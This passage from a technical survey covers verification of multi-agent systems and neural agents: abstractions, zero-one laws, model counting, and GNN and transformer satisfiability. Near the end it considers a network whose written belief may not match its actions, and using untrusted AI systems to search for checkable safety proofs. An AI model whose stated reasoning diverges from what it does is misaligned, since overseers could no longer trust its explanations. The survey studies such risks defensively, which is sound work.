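Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm solves the parameterised problem in general (their paper is mentioned in *Two three pages papers*, 2012). *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof in which each agent simulates one cell of a Turing machine's tape.

Suppose the robots stand in a row and can exchange messages with their neighbours. Each stores the symbol in its cell, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. When the head moves, one robot passes the state to the next. If the head would leave the row, all the robots stop. A fleet of n robots therefore reaches Halt exactly when the machine halts without using more than n cells. Some fleet reaches Halt if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided whether every fleet avoids Halt would solve the halting problem.

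Every program still has a cut-off. If some fleet reaches Halt, the size of the smallest such fleet is a cut-off, and otherwise the number 1 is a cut-off. The proof shows that no algorithm can compute a cut-off for every program.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) represents fleets of every size with first-order formulas, without using cut-offs or finite abstractions. It also identifies a class of systems for which safety is decidable.

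### Guarantees in one direction

Without a bisimilar abstraction, a verifier can use one that matches the real system in only one direction. An over-approximation can copy every run of the real system but may allow additional runs. An under-approximation contains only runs that the real system can copy but may omit some. For requirements that every run must meet, they give these guarantees:

| Abstraction | If the requirement is true in it | If the requirement is false in it |
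|---|---|---|
| Bisimilar | True in the real system | False in the real system |
| Over-approximation | True in the real system | Inconclusive |
| Under-approximation | Inconclusive | False in the real system |

Suppose the robot now only moves crates from the dock to the shelf, and the abstraction has just two states, Empty and NotEmpty. The abstraction can stay in NotEmpty, because moving one of several crates leaves others behind, or it can go to Empty. It never leaves Empty, which proves that an empty dock stays empty. But it also allows a run that stays in NotEmpty forever, so we can't use it to prove that the robot eventually empties the dock, even though the real robot does so in at most 20 steps.

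*Verification of Non-Uniform and Unbounded Artifact-Centric Systems* shows that even systems that are neither bounded nor uniform have finite over-approximations. The paper uses a counting system like the display above. The abstraction of this system has a single state, which divides the numbers into the current one and the rest. A number joins the rest when the next one appears, but in the abstraction it can become current again. The abstraction therefore can't be used to prove that no number returns, although this is true of the counting system.

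Adding an unbounded log of all previous numbers makes the proof work, because the abstraction then separates earlier numbers from later ones, and earlier numbers never become current again. In general, the definition of these abstractions doesn't provide a way to compute them, but *Verification of Non-Uniform and Unbounded Artifact-Centric Systems* outlines a construction for a class of systems it calls weakly uniform, which includes both versions of the counter.

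### Measured reductions

Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, build approximations by removing variables from the description of each agent, without first generating the full system. They tested the method on a model of postal voting, checking whether the number of votes counted never exceeds the number of ballot packages sent, and whether that number never exceeds the number of voters. With six voters and two candidates, their best over-approximation reduced the number of states from 34.1 million to 207,000 and the time from 170 seconds to about 2. With one candidate, they could check nine voters instead of six before running out of memory.

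Under-approximations also removed most of the states but saved no time. The requirement in that test was false, and the model checker found a violation almost immediately even in the full system.

In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a model of Estonian elections with time limits. With four voters and three candidates, one abstraction reduced 79 million states to 400,000, while another left the number almost unchanged. The user has to choose which variables to remove, and Kim and colleagues recommend asking an expert on the system. They say abstractions that lose no information typically shrink the state space by at most a factor of ten.

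Even with abstraction, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of voters. In the Estonian model with one candidate, each additional voter multiplies the number of states by about 50 without abstraction and by about 10 with the best abstraction. The tool can therefore handle seven voters instead of four, which is still far fewer than in a real election. A cut-off, where one exists, would cover any number of voters.

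### An agent with an unbounded document store

An agent might answer questions using a document store that people keep adding to. It can have up to ten documents open at once, and it must never send a confidential document outside the company.

The system is unbounded if the store is part of the state, but the designer can leave the store out and let the action Open(d) bring in any document d with any label. Each state then contains at most ten documents. If actions take at most two documents and the requirement uses at most two variables, 22 abstract documents are enough.

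This model is an over-approximation of the real system. In some of its runs, a document is confidential when the agent first opens it and public when the agent opens it again. If we prove in the model that the agent never leaks a confidential document, the proof also applies to the real store. But a violation found in the model may be a false alarm, and we can't use the model to prove that the agent is able to find a particular document.

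Uniformity holds if the agent's program uses only the documents' labels, but not if it chooses the newest document or compares file sizes. It also fails if the agent acts on a document's contents, because swapping two documents with the same label could then change its behaviour. The designer can restore uniformity by letting the modelled agent take any available action after reading any document. The designer can then prove only requirements that hold whatever the documents contain, for example because ordinary code blocks every attempt to send a confidential document outside.

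The agent's beliefs are harder to bound. Any unread document may contradict its answer, so the number of facts it considers possible grows with the store. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that their method must leave out any property that is unknown for infinitely many objects. A verifier can therefore use it to check whether the agent knows that none of its open documents contradicts the answer, but not whether it knows this about the whole store. The agent must also discard its beliefs about most documents after closing them, as the hunter forgets old dungeons. If it keeps a permanent note on every document it reads, its beliefs are no longer bounded.

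## Truth in almost all large structures

A large domain usually makes verification harder, but it can also make a question easier. Any given first-order sentence is either true in almost all large structures or false in almost all of them, and an algorithm can determine which without examining any of the structures. We can infer little from this about warehouses that satisfy particular rules, because such warehouses are extremely rare among all structures. Reasoning about them requires counting the structures that satisfy the rules.

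### The zero-one law

Consider all structures on the objects 1 to n, and give each the same weight. Picking one at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for every possible fact. The rules from the small warehouse are then true in these shares of the structures:

| Rule | 5 objects | 10 objects | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fragile object is somewhere | 0.924 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Every place that holds something has a way out | 0.858 | 0.990 | 1 |
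| Nothing is in two places | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |

The one-place rule holds in so few structures because it lets each object be in no place or exactly one, which allows only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible sets of places. The share of structures that satisfy the rule is therefore ((n + 1)/2ⁿ)ⁿ.

The zero-one law says that every first-order sentence behaves in one of these two ways:

> If a first-order sentence contains only relation symbols and equality, the share of n-object structures in which it is true tends to 0 or 1 as n grows.

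Glebskii and colleagues proved the law in 1969. Fagin proved it independently in *Probabilities on Finite Models* (1976) and showed that the share approaches its limit exponentially fast. *Zero-one laws for provability logic* (2021) recounts that Rudolf Carnap had already proved the law for languages with only unary relations.

The law also holds for first-order logic with least fixed points. This gives another proof that fixed-point logic can't express evenness without an order, since "the number of objects is even" is true for every even n and false for every odd n, so its probability has no limit. Existential second-order logic can express evenness, by saying that some relation divides the objects into pairs, so the law fails there. Kolaitis and Vardi's *0-1 Laws for Fragments of Existential Second-Order Logic* surveys whether the law holds when the first-order part must have a certain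 pattern of quantifiers. If equality is allowed, the law holds for exactly those patterns, such as exists-forall, for which finite satisfiability is decidable.

### Extension axioms

In a random graph with 100 nodes, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes is joined. A third node is a neighbour of both members of a given pair with probability 1/4, so the probability that none of the other 98 nodes is a common neighbour is (3/4)⁹⁸, or about 5.7 × 10⁻¹³. There are 4,950 pairs, so the probability that some pair lacks a common neighbour is at most 4,950 times as large, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹.

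Extension axioms generalise "every pair has a common neighbour". Each of them states that for any m different objects, some further object is related to them in a specified way. With a single binary relation, the specification settles 2m + 1 facts: whether the new object links to each of the m objects, whether each of them links to it, and whether it links to itself. Fagin shows that the axiom fails in at most this share of structures:

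nᵐ · (1 − 1/2^(2m+1))^(n−m)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose m objects, and the second is the probability that none of the remaining objects fits. The second factor shrinks exponentially, so the product tends to 0.

The Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game completes the proof. Take a sentence with q nested quantifiers and any two structures that satisfy all extension axioms for fewer than q objects. Whatever Spoiler picks in one structure, an extension axiom guarantees an object in the other that is related to the earlier picks in the same way. Duplicator therefore wins, so the sentence has the same truth value in both structures, and hence in all structures that satisfy these axioms. There are only finitely many of these axioms, so the share of structures that satisfy them all tends to 1.

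Fagin's own proof uses an infinite structure that satisfies every extension axiom. Any two countable structures of this kind are the same up to renaming their elements. A sentence is true in almost all finite structures exactly when it is true in this infinite one.

An algorithm can determine which limit applies by evaluating the sentence recursively, as in model checking. At each quantifier, it tries the objects chosen so far and every possible way a new object could relate to them, since the extension axioms guarantee that all of these occur. It needs to store only the facts about the chosen objects. Grandjean proved in *Complexity of the first-order theory* that the problem is PSPACE-complete, a result that Kolaitis and Vardi report for languages with a fixed maximum number of arguments per relation.

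Truth in almost all finite structures is therefore decidable, although truth in all of them is not. For example, the sentence φ(M) from the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem requires a relation that arranges the objects in a line, and only n! of the 2^(n²) binary relations on n objects do that. So ¬φ(M) is true in almost all finite structures whether or not the machine M halts, and we can decide this without solving the halting problem.

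### Why the law rarely helps a verifier

The algorithm can refute some rules, because a rule that is false in almost all finite structures has a finite counterexample. But a rule that is true in almost all of them may still be false in the structure the robot works in.

A verifier usually has to determine whether the layout rules imply a safety property. If the rules include the one-place rule, their conjunction is false in almost all structures, so the implication is true in almost all structures for any safety property, even a contradiction. The algorithm's answer, "true in almost all structures", therefore provides no information about safety.

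The limit can also be a poor guide to structures of realistic size. For an extension axiom about ten objects, Fagin's upper bound on the probability that the axiom fails is above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until the structure has more than 400 million elements.

The law itself fails for many languages that a designer might use:

- With a constant, the sentence Fragile(vase) is true in exactly half of all structures.
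- With a function, suppose that exactly one belt leaves each stop of a conveyor. The probability that no belt leads back to its own stop is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1/e, or about 37%.
- With a built-in order, "the first object is fragile" is again true in half of all structures. Compton, Henson and Shelah, in *Nonconvergence, undecidability, and intractability in asymptotic problems*, show that with an order and a binary relation some first-order sentences have no limit at all. They also show that for any rational number between 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide which sentences have a limit within that bound.

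The most serious problem is that a real warehouse doesn't resemble a random structure. In a random structure with 10,000 objects, a typical item is in about 5,000 places at once. One could try to fix this by considering only structures in which the one-place rule is true, but the zero-one law doesn't survive the restriction. Each object then has n + 1 possible locations, counting "nowhere", and is fragile or not, which makes 2n + 2 combinations. The tracking rule excludes just one, a fragile object that is nowhere. It is therefore true in this share of the remaining structures:

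((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))ⁿ

The share tends to 1/√e, or about 61%, although the tracking rule is true in almost all structures without the restriction.

Under other premises, a statement's probability may have no limit. In an example like one of Fagin's, the premise is that the robots form pairs with at most one left over. The probability that no robot is left over is then 1 if the number of robots is even and 0 if it is odd. But Fagin proves that the law still holds under some premises, such as that all links run both ways and no place links to itself.

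Another approach replaces the fair coins with a more realistic probability distribution. *Asymptotic Expressivity of Inference Frameworks* studies distributions that come from a probabilistic network. For networks whose formulas combine values only by continuous functions, the paper shows how to approximate query probabilities without reference to the size of the domain.

### Degrees of belief from counting worlds

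An agent that can't prove a claim may still need to know how likely it is. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, propose the random-worlds method, which counts structures to find out. Let KB be everything the agent knows. For a domain of N objects, the agent's degree of belief in φ is:

(number of structures in which KB and φ are true) / (number of structures in which KB is true)

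The agent usually knows only that N is large, so the method takes the limit as N grows. It treats all structures consistent with KB as equally likely, on the grounds that any information favouring one over another would already be in KB.

The knowledge base KB can contain statistics as well as first-order sentences. Statistics are treated as approximate, because "exactly 80% of the dented boxes contain broken items" would imply that the number of dented boxes is a multiple of five. Each statistic therefore has a small tolerance, and the definition takes the limit as the domain size N grows before taking the limit as the tolerances shrink to 0.

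Suppose a robot knows that about 80% of items in dented boxes are broken and that item 17 is in a dented box. We can group together structures that differ only in which object "item 17" refers to. Within a group, the name can refer to any object in a dented box, and about 80% of these are broken. Item 17 is therefore broken in about 80% of the structures in every group, so the degree of belief that it is broken is 0.8. If the robot also knows that item 17 is blue, this doesn't change unless something in KB connects colour with damage.

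When all relations are unary, computers can often calculate these degrees of belief. With k unary relations there are 2ᵏ kinds of object, and a structure's entropy measures how evenly its objects are spread over these kinds. Structures with high entropy vastly outnumber the rest. For example, there are more than 10³⁵ times as many ways to mark 500 of 1,000 objects as fragile as to mark 300. Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, show that it is often enough to find the highest-entropy proportions that KB allows, because almost all structures consistent with KB have proportions close to these. If KB contains no statistics and has arbitrarily large models, the limit always exists and an algorithm can compute it.

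With binary relations, no algorithm can compute degrees of belief in general. Suppose KB specifies that the objects form a line and that the relations record the run of a Turing machine M, as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, with M's configuration staying fixed after it halts. Every structure with N objects that satisfies KB records the same first N − 1 steps. The degree of belief in "M has halted by the last recorded time" is therefore 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't, so computing it would solve the halting problem. Grove, Halpern and Koller (1996), in *Asymptotic conditional probabilities*, prove that even whether the limit defining a degree of belief exists is highly undecidable. Bacchus and colleagues reply that typical knowledge bases don't encode Turing machines.

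A more troubling objection is that the results depend on the designer's vocabulary. If White is the only relation and KB is empty, the degree of belief that a given crate is white is 1/2. If the designer adds the relations Red and Blue and a rule that every crate that isn't white is either red or blue, but not both, it falls to 1/3, even though the agent has learned nothing about the crate. Bacchus and colleagues concede that this seems to be a serious problem. They cite a result by Halpern and Koller that essentially any interesting method that goes beyond deduction depends on the representation in this way. They also suggest that some answers are more robust than others. The 0.8 for item 17 comes from a statistic, while the 1/2 for the white crate comes only from the choice of vocabulary.

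The method also fails to learn from samples, at least when KB describes the sample in the obvious way. Suppose the robot inspects 1,000 crates and finds 90% of them intact. The degree of belief that any other crate is intact remains 1/2, because the counted structures include every combination of intact and damaged crates outside the sample, whatever the sample contains. Bacchus and colleagues describe a variant, called random propensities, that does learn from samples, but too readily. Given "all giraffes are tall", it leads to the conclusion that almost everything is tall.

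### Exact counting for a known number of objects

A verifier that knows the number of objects doesn't need to take a limit. *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) studies how to count the structures of a given size in which a sentence is true. In the weighted version, every fact has a weight, the weight of a structure is the product of the weights of its facts, and the answer is the total weight of the structures in which the sentence is true. The problem is symmetric if all facts of the same relation have the same weight. Giving a fact weight w corresponds to making it true with probability w/(1 + w), independently of the other facts.

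For example, suppose there are n places, and the sentence is "every place has a way out", or ∀x ∃y Link(x, y). For the sentence to be true, each place can link to any set of places except the empty one, which gives (2ⁿ − 1)ⁿ structures. With 1,000 places and a probability of 1% for each link, the sentence is true with probability (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 96%.

Now suppose some places are loading areas and some are restricted, and the rule is that no link leads from a loading area to a restricted place:

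∀x ∀y ((Loading(x) ∧ Restricted(y)) → ¬Link(x, y))

If there are k loading areas and m restricted places, the rule forbids km links and leaves the other n² − km free. The number of structures that obey it is the sum, over all k and m from 0 to n, of:

C(n, k) · C(n, m) · 2^(n² − km)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n places. For two places, the sum is 161, out of 256 structures. For 100 places, the sum has 10,201 terms, but there are 2¹⁰²⁰⁰ structures.

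Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that a similar method works for every sentence of FO², the two-variable fragment. It has four steps:

1. Remove each ∃. To do this, replace ∀x ∃y ψ(x, y) with ∀x ∀y (ψ(x, y) → A(x)), where A is a new relation that contributes a factor of 1 when A(x) is true and −1 when it is false. If x has a suitable y, A(x) must be true and the weight doesn't change. If not, A(x) can be true or false, and the two contributions cancel.
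2. Sort the objects into kinds, according to the facts that involve only one object.
3. For every two kinds, add up the weights of all permitted ways to relate an object of one kind to an object of the other. Different pairs of objects share no binary facts, so these totals can be multiplied.
4. Add up the results for all ways of distributing the n objects over the kinds.

The time is polynomial in n for any fixed sentence, because with c kinds there are at most (n + 1)ᶜ distributions. But ten unary relations give 1,024 kinds, so the exponent can be very large.

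Counting models is probably much harder for some sentences with three variables. Beame and colleagues construct one whose models encode the accepting runs of a nondeterministic Turing machine. Each run appears once for every ordering of the n objects, so dividing the number of models by n! gives the number of accepting runs. Counting the models of this sentence is complete for #P₁, a class of counting problems whose input is a single number written as a row of 1s. It can be done in polynomial time only if every problem in #P₁ can.

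This also explains why an early attempt to prove the zero-one law failed. Fagin first looked for a formula for the number of models of each sentence, planning to compute the limit from it. Beame and colleagues' result implies that, under the same assumption, no such formula is computable in polynomial time for every sentence.

### Counting under the layout rules

The one-place rule isn't in FO², but counting remains polynomial when it is added. *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (Kuusisto and Lutz, 2018) shows this for one requirement of the form "for every x there is exactly one y". According to *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026), Ondřej Kuželka extended the result in 2021 to all of C², which covers the tracking, one-place and exit rules.

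A verifier can therefore check bounded validity one size at a time by counting the counterexamples with n objects. Dividing that count by the number of n-object structures that obey the rules gives the share of permitted layouts that are unsafe. For the tracking rule in five-object warehouses that obey the one-place rule, this share is 1 − (11/12)⁵, or about 35%.

Recent work extends model counting to requirements that C² can't express. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* covers domains whose objects are ordered, and *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (2025) covers special requirements on two relations at once. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (2026) covers rules such as "every pallet holds an even number of crates". *Towards Practical First-Order Model Counting* (2025) notes that researchers have also adapted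 counting algorithms to draw random samples. A tester could use such a sampler to generate random warehouses that obey the layout rules. Deciding each fact by coin toss would be impractical, because even with ten objects only about one structure in 5 × 10¹⁹ obeys the one-place rule.

Weighted counting can also handle rules with exceptions. If a rule in a Markov logic network has weight 3, each case where it holds makes a structure three times as likely as if the rule failed there. Beame and colleagues turn this into ordinary weighted counting by adding a new relation R of weight 1/2, which must be true wherever the rule fails. A case where the rule fails then contributes a factor of 1/2, while a case where it holds contributes 1 + 1/2, three times as much, because R can be false or true there.

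All these methods rely on symmetry, which detailed information about individual objects can destroy. If every link and every label has its own probability, computing the probability of even the rule about loading areas is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. A large record of known facts is still manageable if it has bounded Boolean rank, which means that each relation is made up of at most a fixed number of blocks. A block relates everything in one set to everything in another. A stock record with a million items in 50 places needs at most 50 blocks, one for each place and its contents. A one-way corridor needs a separate block for every link, so its rank grows with its length.

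## Verifying an agent that is a neural network

So far the robot's beliefs and plans have been formulas or structures. If a neural network controls the robot, a verifier can try to prove something about the network's output on every possible input, or check only the sentences and plans the network writes.

### Graph neural networks and counting

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a labelled graph. For example, the graph could be a floor plan with a few numbers attached to each place, and the network could flag the places where the robot should slow down. In each layer, the network adds up the numbers of each node's neighbours. A small ordinary neural network then computes the node's new numbers from these totals and the node's own numbers. After the last layer, the graph neural network flags a node if a weighted sum of its numbers passes a threshold.

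Such a network can evaluate formulas. Let fragile(v) be 1 if place v holds something fragile and 0 otherwise, and let clip(z) be z cut off at 0 and 1. Then this expression is 1 if at least two neighbours of v hold something fragile, and 0 otherwise:

clip(fragile(w₁) + … + fragile(wₘ) − 1), where w₁, …, wₘ are the neighbours of v

Similarly, 1 − a computes "not a", and clip(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". With enough layers, a network can compute any formula of graded modal logic, whose quantifiers have the form ∃≥k y (Link(x, y) ∧ ψ(y)), meaning "at least k neighbours of x satisfy ψ". *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) describes this logic as the guarded fragment of C², the two-variable logic with counting.

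Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that these networks can compute no other first-order properties of nodes. The numbers a network computes for a node depend only on the node's own label, how many neighbours it has with each label, how many neighbours those have, and so on. Every node has two neighbours in a loop of six unlabelled nodes, and the same is true in two separate loops of three, so no network of this kind can distinguish the two layouts, whatever its size. The networks can also compute some properties that first-order logic cannot express. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example of whether a node has more neighbours with one label than with another.

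Many graph networks also have a global readout, which adds up the numbers of all nodes in the graph and makes the total available to each node. These networks can compute every property in C². For five years nobody knew whether C² also covers all their first-order properties, until Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, found one that it doesn't cover. Their network tests whether the links arrange all nodes in a line, with a link from each node to every later one. C² can't express this, but the network can test it by counting:

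1. A node with n incoming links gets the number 10ⁿ.
2. Each node adds up the numbers of the nodes that link to it. In a line, a node with three incoming links gets 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, and in general the total is a row of n ones.
3. The readout checks that every total has this form and that no two nodes have the same number of incoming links.

A verifier therefore can't translate every network with a readout into C² and use the decision procedure for that logic.

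### Transformers and majority

A transformer reads a string of tokens. The string is a finite structure whose objects are the positions, with their order and a unary relation for each token. In each attention layer, the network computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores at each position into weights that add to 1, and uses these weights to average the vectors stored at all positions. If the weights are equal and a vector entry is 0 or 1 at every position, the average of that entry is the fraction of positions where it is 1.

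The logical counterpart of this operation is the majority quantifier. M i φ(i) is true if φ holds at half or more of the positions. For example, take a log in which every entry is a pick or a drop:

M i Pick(i) ∧ M i Drop(i) ∧ ¬∃i ∃j (Drop(i) ∧ Pick(j) ∧ i < j)

This sentence requires equal numbers of picks and drops, with all the picks first. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that every transformer classifier whose number of bits per number grows at most logarithmically with input length is equivalent to a first-order sentence with majority quantifiers. The same sentence works for inputs of every length. The logic can also refer to the binary digits of a position.

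Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that the converse is true, but *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves an exact match for a transformer variant that averages over the highest-scoring positions and has blank tokens added to its input. For a sentence with k variables and an input of length n, nᵏ blank tokens give each assignment of the variables its own position. The network stores the truth values of the subformulas at these positions, much as bottom-up model checking stores them in a table.

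Transformers that store numbers in a fixed number of bits are weaker, because they round very small attention weights to 0. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a transformer can attend equally to about 67 million tokens with a common 16-bit format, but to only about 2,000 with 8 bits. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that no fixed-precision transformer can recognise the logs above at every length.

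These results cover a single pass through the network. A language model usually writes intermediate text, and each new token becomes part of its input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how this extends what transformers can compute. If the intermediate text can be polynomially long, one standard kind of transformer recognises exactly the properties in P, which are also the properties that fixed-point logic expresses on ordered structures. Without a limit on length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax attention, the kind that deployed models use. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such idealised model, whether it will ever produce a given token.

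Translating a transformer into a logical sentence doesn't make it verifiable, even for a single pass. Evaluating the sentence on a given input only gives the answer that running the network would give. No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers, whether some input makes it true, and *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) shows that this holds even for sentences with only two variables.

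### Does the network accept anything?

Most research on verifying neural networks studies satisfiability, the question of whether a network accepts at least one input. Checking a safety property reduces to this question. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) gives the example of a graph neural network that detects bots in a social network and must flag every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute. The paper builds a formula that describes the network's computation and adds the conditions that an account sends at least 100 messages a minute and that the network doesn't flag it. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the requirement fails, and any model of it is a counterexample.

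*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of idealised transformers. The proof reduces a tiling problem to satisfiability by constructing a transformer that checks whether its input describes a correct tiling, much as the sentence φ(M) in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem checks a grid. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

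Even for much simpler transformers, no algorithm can decide whether a given network accepts at least one string. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers with two softmax layers and no information about token order can still compare polynomials in the number of times each token occurs. For example, one such network accepts exactly the strings in which the number a of picks and the number b of drops satisfy a² = 2b² + 1, such as a string with three picks and two drops. An algorithm that decided whether such networks accept any string could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved impossible in 1970.

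### Why finite precision is not enough

Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes satisfiability decidable. For example, a recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers. With D numbers of k bits each, it has at most 2^(kD) possible states, so it is a finite automaton, and a verifier can search it for a path to an accepting state. But a network with only 100 numbers of 8 bits each can have 2⁸⁰⁰ states, or more than 10²⁴⁰, which makes the search infeasible.

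Transformers can be even more compact. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove that some fixed-precision transformers are doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent finite automaton. In their model, attention selects a single position instead of averaging over many. They use inputs that describe a tape by giving each cell a binary address:

0000 a₁ # 0001 a₂ # 0010 a₃ # … # 1111 a₁₆ #

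A small transformer can check that the addresses count upwards and that neighbouring symbols are compatible. With n-bit addresses, the tape has 2ⁿ cells, and a Turing machine with that much tape can run for about 2^(2ⁿ) steps before it halts. The shortest input that the transformer accepts may have to record the whole run, which can be roughly 10³⁸ steps with seven-bit addresses. Testing inputs up to any practical length would then find no accepted input, even though one exists. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input (the satisfiability problem) is EXPSPACE-complete.

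Limiting the length of the input makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. Satisfiability is then NP-complete if time is measured against the length limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in the limit. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that proving the absence of a forbidden output is coNP-complete even for transformers with two attention layers of one head each. Anyone who finds a bad input can demonstrate the fault by running the network on it, but there may be no short proof that no bad input exists. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the network has to try every input in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

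The table compares the main cases. In the table's cases of graph networks with exact numbers, values are clipped and, unless stated otherwise, the set of labels is finite.

| Network | Numbers | Limit on the input | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, neighbours only | Exact | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Graph network, neighbours only, any fraction as a label | Exact | At most three neighbours per node | NEXPTIME-complete |
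| Graph network with readout | Exact | None | Undecidable |
| Graph network, neighbours only | Fixed number of bits | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Graph network with readout | Fixed number of bits | None | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Graph network with readout | Fixed number of bits | Number of nodes | NP-complete |
| Transformer with two softmax layers | Exact | None | Undecidable |
| Transformer that attends to single positions | Fixed number of bits | None | EXPSPACE-complete |

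Without clipping, the first case in the table becomes undecidable too. The result for graphs with at most three neighbours per node is new. Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, credits GPT-6 Astra with the idea for the proof. A single fraction can store a Turing machine's tape, with one digit per cell. If x stores the tape in base b, then (x + a)/b adds the symbol a at the front and bx − a removes it, so a network can carry out the machine's steps with simple arithmetic. The input graph is a binary tree. Its root stores the start and end of a run, the root's two children store the start and end of each half, and so on down to single steps. A network with about n layers can therefore check a run of 2ⁿ steps. If each number has a fixed number of bits, long tapes no longer fit into the labels.

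Fixed precision is the realistic assumption for graph networks. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) found that storing the weights in 8 bits usually changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. A particular trained network may be much easier to verify than the worst case. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes research on verifying transformers as sparse.

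A verifier could settle for estimating how often a network accepts. *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (Ghosh, 2026) studies the complexity of counting the graphs that a graph network accepts, and provides a program that estimates their share by random sampling. Some classes of graph networks obey a zero-one law, meaning that the probability of accepting a random graph tends to 0 or 1 as the graph grows. But a low share of bad cases among all graphs is again weak evidence about real warehouses.

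### From words to formulas

If proving properties of the network is infeasible, a verifier can check what the network writes. Somebody then has to translate requirements, plans and beliefs into logic, and the proof doesn't show that the translation is correct.

Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, the standard input language for planners, had the right meaning. Most translations were syntactically valid, so a planner would have accepted many of the wrong ones. The lower figure matches the published result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the Planetarium benchmark, and current models probably do better. Dantas and colleagues also give the lowest certainty rating to seven of their survey's nine main findings. But even if the error rate is low, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of rules. If each of ten rules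 has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

Some translation errors are detectable with the methods for decidable fragments. Suppose two translators receive the requirement "every robot has a charger" and produce different sentences:

- ∀x (Robot(x) → ∃y Charges(y, x))
- ∃y ∀x (Robot(x) → Charges(y, x))

The second sentence requires one charger that serves all robots. Both sentences are in FO², so an algorithm can decide whether they are equivalent and, if they aren't, construct a structure where one is true and the other is false. Here that structure could be a warehouse with two robots, each with its own charger. The operator can judge whether this warehouse meets the requirement without reading either formula. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of first-order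 sentences. And if the two translators make the same mistake, comparing their formulas won't reveal it.

A fixed set of requirement types, as in CaMeLoT, also reduces errors but excludes requirements that nobody anticipated.

### Does the network act on what it writes?

A correct translation of a plan is enough if ordinary code carries out exactly the plan that the verifier checked, however the network produced it. Checking a stated belief establishes less, because the network's actions may not depend on that belief. Suppose the robot's network writes "the aisle is clear" and then outputs a command to drive. A verifier can check that the sentence follows from the sensor record, but the network might have output the same command after writing "the aisle is blocked".

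To rule this out, the verifier would have to prove that no input makes the network write "blocked" and then output the command to drive. That is a satisfiability question about the network, with the difficulties described above. Testing can reveal such an input but can't show that none exists. A designer can avoid the problem by having ordinary code refuse the command unless a checker has derived "the aisle is clear" from the sensor record. The guarantee then depends on the sensors, the checker and the code, but not on whether the network's commands agree with its written reasoning.

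### Guarantees relative to a world model

David Dalrymple and colleagues generalised this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, using three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

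For the warehouse, the world model could be a transition system that covers the robots, the stock and the people walking through the aisles. The specification could be a temporal formula, or an upper limit on the probability of a collision.

One good reason to use this approach is that a proof covers situations nobody thought to test. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is comparatively easy, so an untrusted AI system can do the searching. This works at least for software, where language models have written machine-checked proofs for libraries and planning programs. Also, if the verifier checks each proposed plan, it doesn't need to analyse the network.

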